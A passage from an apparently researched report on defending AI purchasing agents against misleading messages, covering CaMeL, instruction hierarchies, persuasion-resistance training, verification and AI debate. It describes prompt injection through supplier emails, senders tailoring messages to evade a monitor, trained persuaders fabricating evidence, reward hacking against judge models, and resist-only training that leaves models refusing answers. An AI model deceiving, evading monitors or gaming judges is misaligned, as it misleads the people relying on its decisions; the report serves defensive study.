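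The warden is instructed to look for false urgency, borrowed authority, guilt and growing pressure. A sender that knew this could stay calm and polite and mislead by leaving out facts. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test such a sender, since the adversary's general instructions don't mention a warden. The evidence from groups of agents is discouraging, because a monitor rarely flagged the insider that Ju and colleagues trained.

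The warden reads the sender's messages, so a sender could also tailor them to the warden, for example by describing a deadline as the hospital's own policy. A fairer test would tell the sender about the warden and reward the sender only for changing the receiver's decision without setting off an alarm.

### Keeping outside text out of the plan

The harness and the warden are both meant to limit how much a misleading message affects the receiver's judgement. Other designs prevent outside text from determining the agent's actions. In the two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text.

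CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and returns the values the plan needs. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules.

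Suppose a supplier's email tells the purchasing agent to send a deposit to a new bank account. The planning model never reads the email, so the email can't add a payment to the plan. But if the plan already includes a deposit, the quarantined model might return the false account number as an ordinary value, and Willison's pattern alone would not prevent this. With CaMeL, the hospital can require that account numbers come from its own records. The interpreter then refuses the payment because the number is labelled as coming from the email.

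*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for such attacks, while agents do their tasks about as well as before. CaMeL can also protect systems of several agents. In one example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an injected instruction reaches a database agent and then the agent that coordinates it. Both agents receive the instruction as tool output, so it cannot change either agent's plan.

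None of this helps if the supplier lies about its pump. Suppose the true yearly fault rate is 3% but the supplier's email lists it as 0.2%. The quarantined model correctly extracts the 0.2% figure, and the interpreter labels it as coming from the supplier. The plan then ranks the pump first and orders 400. Every step followed the hospital's instructions, and the outside text contained no commands.

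A hospital can still use the labels against false claims. It could accept a supplier's own figures for small orders but require a laboratory's figures for large ones. If the plan has the quarantined model choose the best pump, the model forms its opinion while reading the sales pitches, so they can again sway the decision. A persuasive style has much less influence if the model only has to report the price, the fault rate and the delivery date.

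A narrow plan misses any information it wasn't designed to extract. For example, a recall notice at the bottom of an email would never reach the planning model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better plans would help with foreseeable events, such as recalls, but the planning model would still have to include them in the plan before the email is read.

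A sender that knows about the separation would stop giving orders and instead falsify the figures that buyers usually ask for. So when the separation works well, a larger share of the remaining attacks will be lies.

### Whose instructions count

Model developers also write rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. The spec's fundamental rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, in that order. Tool output, quoted text and anything marked as untrusted have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. A message from a supplier's agent saying "cancel the other orders" should therefore have no more effect than the same words on a web page.

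The ranking depends on how the receiver's software delivers the message. The *Model Spec* lists the roles a message can have, such as user or tool, but has no separate role for other agents. If the hospital's software passes on a supplier's message as the output of a tool, the message has no authority. If the software pastes the same words into the user's message without quotation marks or an untrusted label, they count as the user's instructions. An organisation that builds such an agent should check how its software delivers messages before it spends money on more sophisticated defences.

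The rule also covers messages between agents that work for the same organisation. Under the *Model Spec*, an agent gains no authority from text it reads in a file or on a message board, so the "GO" post of July 2026 did not give OpenAI's agents permission to attack.

Writing a rule does not ensure that a model obeys it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. In March 2026 it released training data, described in its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), to make models better at prioritising the most trusted instructions. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's role largely by its style, so a sender can respond by imitating a trusted source.

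Even if the purchasing agent followed the ranking perfectly, it would still have to decide what to believe. OpenAI describes the ranking as a framework for deciding which instructions should apply, and a false fault rate is not an instruction. A sender that knows the rule can write "the other supplier has stopped making spare parts" instead of "do not buy from the other supplier". The first sentence contains no instruction, but it may change the order just as effectively. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update to the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance is more relevant to the hospital's problem, but a model can apply it only if it notices that the premise is false or unsupported.

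## Can models be trained to reject false arguments and still accept corrections?

Developers can also try to train the model itself to recognise false claims, but training can easily reduce one kind of error by increasing another. For example, suppose three purchasing agents each make the same 200 choices. In 140 cases, each agent first picks the right pump and then reads a misleading message. In the other 60, it first picks the wrong pump and then reads a correct message.

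| Agent | Correct choices abandoned (susceptibility) | Wrong choices corrected (receptiveness) | Right choices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 0 of 140 (0%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 140 |
| Always changes its mind | 140 of 140 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 60 |
| Discerning | 14 of 140 (10%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 174 |

The agent that never changes its mind has a perfect susceptibility score, but it misses every correction. A test that used only misleading messages would rank it above the discerning agent, even though the discerning agent ends up with 34 more right choices. Subtracting susceptibility from receptiveness gives a fairer summary, with a score of zero for both agents that ignore a message's content and 70 points for the discerning one.

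### Training in both directions

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training. Two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, a model writes several replies, some under instructions to argue from logic, emotion or credibility, and others under instructions to accept or resist the other model's answer. Each reply starts its own branch, producing a tree of possible conversations.

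A reply gets one point if its answer is right, and it also gets the points of every reply that branches from it. Suppose a model has named Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the other model argues for Sydney. A reply that sticks to Canberra and leads to two more right answers scores three, while a reply that switches to Sydney and leads to no right answers scores zero. The two replies become a training pair, with the first preferred. If the model had started with Sydney and the other had argued for Canberra, the preferred reply would be the one that switched to Canberra.

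The researchers trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. Pairs that rewarded resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance them with pairs that rewarded acceptance. For comparison, they also trained some models only to resist and others only to accept.

In a test with equal numbers of misleading and correct arguments, Llama 3.1 70B without added training kept 55% of its correct answers and accepted 62% of corrections. Balanced training, which taught it both to resist and to accept arguments, raised these figures to 80% and 69%. Training it only to accept raised acceptance of corrections to 66%, but it kept only 42% of its correct answers. Training it only to resist cut acceptance to 14%. This didn't help it keep its correct answers either (51%), perhaps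 because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. In two smaller models, resist-only training did protect correct answers, but acceptance of corrections fell by about two thirds.

Balanced training also improved the 70B model's performance in a team. In one test it discussed trivia questions with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Both models answered independently, and then the one that had gone first was the first to reply to the other's answer. When the untrained 70B model went first, the weaker model often persuaded it to abandon a right answer, and accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when it went second. After balanced training, going first lowered accuracy by only about two points, and the team's average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. On commonsense questions, which the training did not include, the gap between the two orders shrank from 5.3 points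 to 0.8. Reducing the effect of order would be useful to a hospital that combines several agents, because it may not know which is the strongest.

### Three rounds of argument

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* extended this approach to exam questions and to multiple-choice questions about safety. Its test, DuET-PD, first records the model's answer. The model then reads three rounds of arguments for a plausible wrong answer if it was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. After each round, the test repeats the original question but leaves that exchange out of the conversation, so the model gets no sign that it is being tested.

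GPT-4o gave up about half of its correct exam answers in this test. The paper's figure of 27.32% is the model's accuracy over all the questions, including those it had answered wrongly at the start, although the paper describes it as the share of cases in which the model kept its correct stance.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO in two ways. "Resist" training rewarded it for rebutting misleading arguments. "Holistic" training also rewarded it for accepting correct ones.

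| Questions | Training | Susceptibility | Receptiveness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | None | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| Exam | Resist | 7% | 14% | 8 points |
| Exam | Holistic | 74% | 89% | 16 points |
| Safety | None | 94% | 72% | −23 points |
| Safety | Resist | 1% | 1% | 1 point |
| Safety | Holistic | 14% | 70% | 56 points |

Resist training produced something close to an agent that never changes its mind. Holistic training worked well on safety questions, where the model became far less susceptible to false arguments and stayed almost as receptive to corrections as before. On exam questions, the holistically trained model still gave up about three quarters of its correct answers.

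The exam result looks even weaker when measured by how many of the arguments can be misleading before the model gives better answers by ignoring them all. On exam questions, that limit is about 63% without training and only about 67% with holistic training. On safety questions, holistic training raises it from about 23% to 38%. Purchasing decisions probably have more in common with the exam questions, since they depend on facts the model may not know well.

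### Why one error falls as the other rises

The trade-off also appears with other models and methods. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On a fact-checking task, this made Llama 3.1 8B give in less often (by 33 percentage points), but it also made the model correct mistakes less often after reading a relevant reference note (by 54 points). Training on both goals together helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations of model and task it still failed to improve both. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

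The training data may also lack the information the model needs. Yang and Yeung (2026) point out in *Resist, Update, Reject* that standard training pairs reward resisting bare assertions and accepting reasoned testimony, regardless of whether the source is reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on such pairs and gradually put more weight on acceptance. The model learned only how readily to defer to sources in general. As its acceptance of a reliable source rose from zero to 97%, its rejection of a source no better than chance fell from 85% to zero.

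Yang and Yeung's remedy is to have each source state how often it is right. The model should then follow a simple rule. Suppose there are two options, the receiver gives its own choice probability *p*, and a source that is right with probability *r* recommends the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the receiver's own choice is right become

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

The receiver should therefore switch only if *r* is greater than *p*. If the purchasing agent is 80% sure of pump A and a source that is right 75% of the time recommends pump B, the agent should keep pump A but lower its confidence to 57%. If it was only 70% sure of pump A, it should switch.

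DPO on examples of this rule raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. The trained model correctly required more reliability from a source when it was more confident in its own answer, but its threshold was about 10 percentage points too high. Status also influenced it less. When a "senior expert" was only 50% accurate, the model kept its own answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training.

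However, the model relied on the figure in the source's own testimony, not on a separate audit of the source's record. A dishonest supplier could write that it is right 95% of the time. For this kind of training to be safe, the hospital would have to use its own records to calculate each supplier's reliability, and would have to keep suppliers from adding their own figures.

### Practising on persuasive attacks

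In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained models more directly. They collected conversations in which persuasion had made a model abandon a correct yes-or-no answer, then fine-tuned (further trained) six models on 400 such cases each to identify the persuasive tactic and keep the right answer. They compared this with instructing the models to maintain correct answers. The table shows the share of test cases in which four rounds of persuasion failed to move the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

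| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 25% | 12% |

The instruction alone achieved most of the gain that brought GPT-4o mini to a near-perfect result. Fine-tuning did worse than the instruction in three of the six models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a method that adjusts far fewer parameters, so the differences in results may be due to the method as much as the model.

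More seriously, the test measured only resistance. A model that ignored every message would score 100%, and the studies that trained models only to resist suggest this is a real danger. We can't tell from these results whether the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini would still accept a recall notice.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether asking a model to state its confidence would make it more resistant to persuasion. Stating an attitude tends to strengthen it in people, but asking the models for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer lowered their resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question type. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 19 points on average, while Mistral 7B's resistance to the basic arguments rose by 36 points on general-knowledge questions.

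Among the models that gave in, stated confidence tended to fall before the answer changed. A hospital might therefore use a confidence score as an early warning, but it should ask for the score in a separate call to the model so that the request can't affect the decision. It would also have to test this on its own model, since the effect varied so much.

### Real and invented textbooks

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could tell a correction from manipulation, using questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. It kept only questions that a model answered the same way four times in a row. A simulated user then disagreed, pushing the model towards a wrong answer if it had been right and towards the right answer if it had been wrong. In some conversations the user cited a textbook without reporting what it contained.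 The textbook was real if the user was right and invented if the user was wrong.

The researchers scored each model with a measure called *d*′, from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of valid corrections the model accepts, *F* is the share of false claims it accepts, and *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A model that accepts 80% of corrections and 25% of false claims has a *d*′ of about 1.5. If a warning cut those rates to 50% and 6.5%, *d*′ would stay the same, because the model would accept fewer claims of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

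The newest models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, did best. They differ in how much they reason, but both gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations and had a *d*′ between 1.5 and 1.8. Three Ministral models and DeepSeek V3.2 gave in to a wrong user in 53% to 97% of conversations, with a *d*′ below 0.9. The older Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the user nearly every time, whether the user was right or wrong.

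Newer models are not always better, though. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* found that they did worse in three families of small open-weight models. On safety questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 94% of its correct answers, compared with 81% for the older Llama 3 8B. The GPT-6 models may do well because they work the problem out again when challenged. That would help with a mathematics question, but a model can't work out a supplier's unpublished fault rate.

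Five of the seven models, including both GPT-6 models, gave in more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. Citing a textbook also made DeepSeek V3.2 and the Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. More forceful wording generally added little. So a supplier's agent may gain more from citing a report that the purchasing agent can't open than from insisting.

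Basta and colleagues also instructed three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up when re-examined. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B gave in to a wrong user from 97% to 11%, but the rate at which it accepted corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to change its answers in general, and no better at distinguishing valid corrections from false ones. Only Llama improved at this, and some of the improvement may be because it had previously agreed with almost everything.

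The models behaved differently when they had a clear rule to follow. In a second experiment, they worked as customer-support agents and could change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, never broke the rule. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority. A model that is easily talked out of an answer may therefore be safe to use when a trusted system can confirm the one fact its decision depends on.

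The test has two main weaknesses. Each model's right and wrong answers came from different questions, which may not have been equally hard. Also, only the users who were right cited real books, so a model could have done well by recognising famous titles.

### New tactics and trained persuaders

Some of the gains from training carry over to new situations. After balanced training on trivia, Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation in 23% of cases on a separate set of tests, down from 61%. Asking the untrained model whether it was sure cut its accuracy from 73% to 40%, but the trained model's accuracy stayed at 73%.

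It is unclear whether resistance to one tactic implies resistance to others. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five persuasion tactics on models in simulated emergency care and found that each worked between 35% and 39% of the time. It concludes that a model vulnerable to one form of pressure is generally vulnerable to all. But these success rates are averages over many models, and they would look the same if each tactic worked on a different set of models.

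Two other studies suggest that a model can resist one kind of pressure and still give in to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested ten recent models and found almost no correlation between how they responded to a user who stated the opposite opinion and how they responded to one who merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38 percentage points when the user stated an opinion but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed its answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 13 and 22 points respectively. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the kind of pressure that worked best on one model was among the least effective on the other. A developer should therefore leave some tactics out of training and test the model on those.

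The training studies described here used scripted messages or arguments from models that had not practised against the receiver. Senders that have practised are a harder test. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* found that a sender trained by reinforcement learning can also persuade receivers it was not trained against, and *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* found that such a sender may fabricate much more evidence. To test whether a receiver's training holds up, researchers could train a new sender against the finished receiver and measure both error rates again. If the receiver becomes as susceptible as it was before training, the training has only made the sender change its approach.

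### Decisions with no answer key

Balanced training requires trainers to know the right answers so they can tell whether the model should have given in. Those answers are easy to get for trivia, but there is no answer key for choosing a research direction, and the hospital may not find out for years whether it chose the best pump.

Models are also easiest to sway on questions they find hard to decide. Huang and Zhang asked models to make judgements about 240 short moral stories, such as whether an action was wrong, without treating any answer as correct. A stated opinion shifted the models' answers by about 40 percentage points more on stories where their own repeated answers were divided than on those they always answered the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 25.5 points on average, but by 92 points on the ten stories it was least certain about. Claude Opus 5 did not shift even on stories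 where its own answers were divided, so not every model has this weakness. Basta and colleagues excluded questions that a model answered inconsistently, so their results may make models look more stable than they would be in a close decision.

The hospital could build a partial answer key from past purchases whose outcomes it knows. It could also train the agent for consistency, which needs no answer key, for example by rewarding it for making the same decision when the same evidence arrives in different words. This would discourage the agent from responding to tone or repetition. But an agent that ignored every message would also earn the reward, so the training would still need some cases with known answers.

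### Evidence or style

A trained model may have learned to weigh evidence, or it may have learned a shortcut that works in the test. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what made one of their trained models switch answers. They could predict its choice 96% of the time from just the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident the messages sounded made no significant difference. These results suggest that a confident style did not sway the model, which is encouraging, but also that its choice depended mostly on its existing knowledge about the two answers rather than on the argument.

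The design of DuET-PD allows a similar shortcut. Models are always given misleading arguments when their first answer is right and correct arguments when it is wrong. If models tend to have lower confidence in their wrong answers, a model could do well by giving up any low-confidence answer, regardless of the arguments. In deployment, the purchasing agent will often have low confidence in its judgement of a pump when a dishonest supplier writes to it, and the same habit would lead it to accept the lie.

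A better test would include cases where the model starts out wrong and someone argues for a different wrong answer. It would also pair the same answer with a sound argument in some runs and a subtly flawed one in others. A model that weighs evidence would follow the sound argument more often, even if the flawed one was better written.

Yang and Yeung trained a model on reliabilities written as decimals, such as 0.80. It decided correctly 81% of the time when tested with percentages, but only 43% of the time when tested with counts such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". The three forms carry the same information, so the model had learned to compare numbers in familiar formats rather than learning a general rule about reliable sources.

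Even a model that weighed arguments perfectly would need evidence to check them against. If a pump came onto the market last month and only its maker has tested it, a false claim that its fault rate is 0.2% may look as plausible as a true one, and no amount of training on trivia will enable the purchasing agent to tell them apart.

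## What can verification, opposing advocates and incentives add?

Even when only a pump's maker holds the evidence, the hospital can obtain it without trusting the maker. It can penalise silence, pay for checks, let rivals answer each other's claims, or make false claims expensive.

### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose a laboratory has graded every supplier's pump. A top-grade pump is worth $3,000 to the hospital, a middle-grade pump $2,000 and a bottom-grade pump $1,000. The three grades are equally common. A supplier can withhold the certificate that shows its pump's grade but can't forge one. The hospital pays what it expects a pump to be worth.

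If every supplier kept quiet, the hospital would pay the average value, $2,000. A supplier with a top-grade pump would therefore show its certificate and get $3,000. The hospital would then infer that any silent supplier had a middle- or bottom-grade pump, worth $1,500 on average, so suppliers of middle-grade pumps would show their certificates too. Only suppliers of bottom-grade pumps would stay silent, and the hospital could safely offer them $1,000. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

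Unravelling stops if the hospital isn't sceptical enough. An agent that keeps paying silent suppliers $2,000 overpays by $1,000 for every bottom-grade pump. Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive. If a certificate costs $600 per pump, a middle-grade supplier nets $1,400 by showing one and $1,500 by staying silent, so it stays silent. Some suppliers may also have no certificate to show. If half the suppliers of each grade have none, a silent supplier's pump is worth $1,750 on average, and bottom-grade suppliers can hide among those with nothing to disclose.

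The hospital can remove most of the innocent explanations by listing in advance the tests it requires, paying for them if necessary, and scoring any blank at the worst possible value. It shouldn't do this for evidence that a good supplier might not have, such as ten-year failure rates for a new pump.

### When a claim is worth checking

Most claims come without a certificate, but the hospital can often check them at a price. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is false, *D* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *R* the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Without a check, the agent expects to lose *qD* by accepting the claim and (1 − *q*)*R* by rejecting it, and it should choose whichever is smaller. A perfectly reliable check avoids that loss, so the agent should check only if the cost *c* is below it:

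*c* < min(*qD*, (1 − *q*)*R*)

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false, and the hospital loses $1,000 if it accepts a false claim and $100 if it rejects a true one. Accepting the claim costs $200 on average and rejecting it costs $80, so a check is worth at most $80. An agent willing to pay up to $200 for a check would sometimes pay too much, because it could reject the claim at an average cost of $80 instead.

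A check is worth most when the agent is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a claim. In this example, that happens when about 9% of such claims are false, and a check is then worth about $91. If only 1% are false, it is worth $10. An unreliable check is worth less. If it clears every true claim but misses one false claim in ten, it leaves an expected loss of $20, which reduces its value from $80 to $60.

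The rule treats the chance that a claim is false as fixed. But if suppliers learn which claims the agent never checks, they can lie in those claims, so the agent should also check some of them at random.

### How well language models spend a checking budget

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested this trade-off with a game called MixTalk. The sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver must estimate all of its 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver can pay to check a few of the sender's claims, but half of the attributes can't be checked. The sender pays a small amount for each attribute it states and a heavy penalty if a check exposes a false claim. Five models played both roles.

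The receivers differed more in how much they spent on checks than in how accurately they judged. In the smaller games, their accuracy scores were all between 0.83 and 0.86. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.83 but spent 1.03 on checks, so its average payoff was −0.20. GPT-5 mini was just as accurate but spent only 0.28, and its average payoff was 0.56.

Better guidance can reduce this waste. The researchers told Grok 4.1 Fast how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim and gave it a spending limit. In the larger games, it then spent 18.7% less on checking without its judgement getting worse. The senders' messages stayed the same in that test, so the savings might shrink once senders learned what the receiver no longer checked.

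Grok 4.1 Fast, as the sender, also played GPT-5 mini under three sets of rules. GPT-5 mini judged best when it saw the true value of anything the sender disclosed, less well when it could check some claims, and worst when it could check none. Without checks, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When disclosed values had to be true, it mostly stopped inventing and left out unfavourable attributes instead. These results come from only one pair of models, and the version without checks also made claims free for the sender, which may explain part of the change.

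A sceptical receiver can cope with omission, but these receivers weren't very sceptical. In the larger games, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini estimated unstated attributes at almost exactly their usual values. Some omissions weren't meant to mislead, since senders had to pay for each statement. Still, a hospital that starts checking claims should expect more omissions, and its agent needs a rule for interpreting missing information.

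### Asking for proof

The receiver had a simpler task in Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim's *AREG* (2026), a workshop study from the machine-learning conference ICML. The receiver held $100, and a sender posing as a friendly fundraiser or salesperson had ten turns to persuade it to hand over as much as possible. Eight models played 280 games, and each earned a higher rating as a receiver than as a sender.

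Even so, the published rates imply that receivers kept all their money in only 80 of the 280 games. GPT-5.2 did so in 65.7% of its games as receiver, but Mixtral 8x7B did so in only 5.7%.

Receivers that asked for proof, such as credentials, tended to lose less (a correlation of 0.38 with successful defence). Refusing outright correlated with slightly worse results (−0.14). These correlations may not be causal, because stronger models may ask for proof more often, and a receiver may refuse outright only when it is already under heavy pressure. Senders also invented credentials, so asking for proof offers little protection unless the receiver can check the reply.

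Keeping all the money was always the best outcome in this game, so the results can't show whether asking for proof preserves good deals. It probably does, because an honest supplier can respond to the request with a test report but can't do anything about a refusal. The hospital's agent should ask before it concedes anything, since 57.5% of the transfers in the game happened in the first three turns.

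Neither study supports choosing a receiver for its skill at persuasion. In MixTalk, the best senders tended to be poor receivers, although GPT-4.1 mini was weak in both roles. In AREG, performance in the two roles correlated at 0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models.

### When rivals expose each other

If the hospital never thought to ask about batteries, it can't infer anything from a supplier's silence about them, but a competitor might raise the subject. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can protect even a naive receiver, one that believes what it reads and draws no conclusions from silence.

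Suppose suppliers A and B each hold the test records for both pumps, and they can leave facts out but can't forge them. If the hospital is about to buy A's pump because A omitted a record showing that B's is better, B gains by producing that record. If A's pump is better, A can answer B's criticism with the relevant records. So whenever the hospital is leaning towards the wrong pump, the other supplier has both the evidence to show this and a reason to present it.

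This protection disappears when both suppliers gain from the same omission. Neither supplier will mention the faulty battery if both pumps use it, or that the hospital's old pumps would last another five years. As with Collina and colleagues' competing advisers, the suppliers' biases have to offset each other. The facts also have to be provable, because a naive receiver has no way to choose between two contradictory claims without proof.

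### Debate before a judge

When neither side can prove its case, the receiver can still have them challenge each other's arguments. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The debaters have no vote, unlike the members of a discussion group. The proposal depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

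Early experiments had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that in 2023 and 2024 debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. The advantage weakened when the judge could also read the text, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advocate.

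More recent work suggests that debate helps people more reliably than it helps AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
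|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. People who heard a single advocate did no better afterwards (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Most of the AI judges already knew the answers to most of the questions, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. The hospital's agent would know much less about a supplier's unpublished fault rate, so debate could help it more, or the debaters could mislead it more easily.

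Debate also does not reliably correct a false belief that the judge already holds. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false general view of the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% under the same instruction.

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues may explain why some AI judges benefit from debate and others don't. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only the proposer. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the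 other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique produced most of the gain. The hospital could therefore have a strong model of its own criticise each supplier's main claims, without waiting for a rival supplier to object, and then have the purchasing agent verify every objection. Before relying on this, the hospital could test on past purchases whether the critic recognises false claims better than the agent does.

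### Judges that respond to style

A debate lets the judge compare two arguments, but a more polished argument can still win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or a strong opening claim meant to anchor the reader. These tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one of six language models, so tricks not selected this way may have less effect, though a determined sender would select its tricks in the same way. The experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides use them.

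Speaking order can also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a significant advantage for the second speaker when debaters took turns. The hospital can reduce this advantage by having both sides write at the same time and showing the judge their arguments in both orders.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a model trained on a judge model's verdicts can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, because the judge's verdict on an answer it sees need not track whether that answer is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this in mathematics. When they rewarded a Gemini model for each solution a weaker judge accepted, the judge accepted more solutions as training went on, while fewer of them were correct.

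The researchers then added a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers, which a hospital wouldn't have, gave 77.3%.

At first, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but cut off some useful detail. The hospital could impose similar limits on suppliers' submissions. The rest of the design would be harder to copy, because one company trained both sides together. Suppliers train their own agents, so the hospital would have to keep improving its critic to match them.

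### False arguments that are too long to refute

Debate also fails if the honest side knows an argument is wrong but can't find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

For example, a supplier might support its fault rate with 200 separate claims about parts, one of them false. If the judge has time to check only one claim and the hospital's critic has to guess which one is false, the critic will pick it in one debate out of 200 on average. The supplier can set this up with little effort, even without knowing which claim is false.

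One proposed reply is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. An honest debater can then win without extraordinary effort, but debate loses its main advantage, that the two sides can go straight to the point in dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers another reply, in which the critic, called the estimator, gives each of the supplier's claims a probability. The supplier wins only by showing that a particular probability is too high or too low, and loses if neither side can find a flaw. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument with effort comparable to its opponent's.

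Some true arguments lose too, because an honest supplier can be sure of winning only if small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. Suppose the 200 claims are independent and the conclusion requires all of them to be true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 13% chance. The judge can't rely on such an argument unless it trusts the probabilities to a fraction of a percentage point. The supplier would have to replace it with an argument less sensitive to such small changes, such as a direct test of the finished pump. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by the earlier definition of this stability condition.

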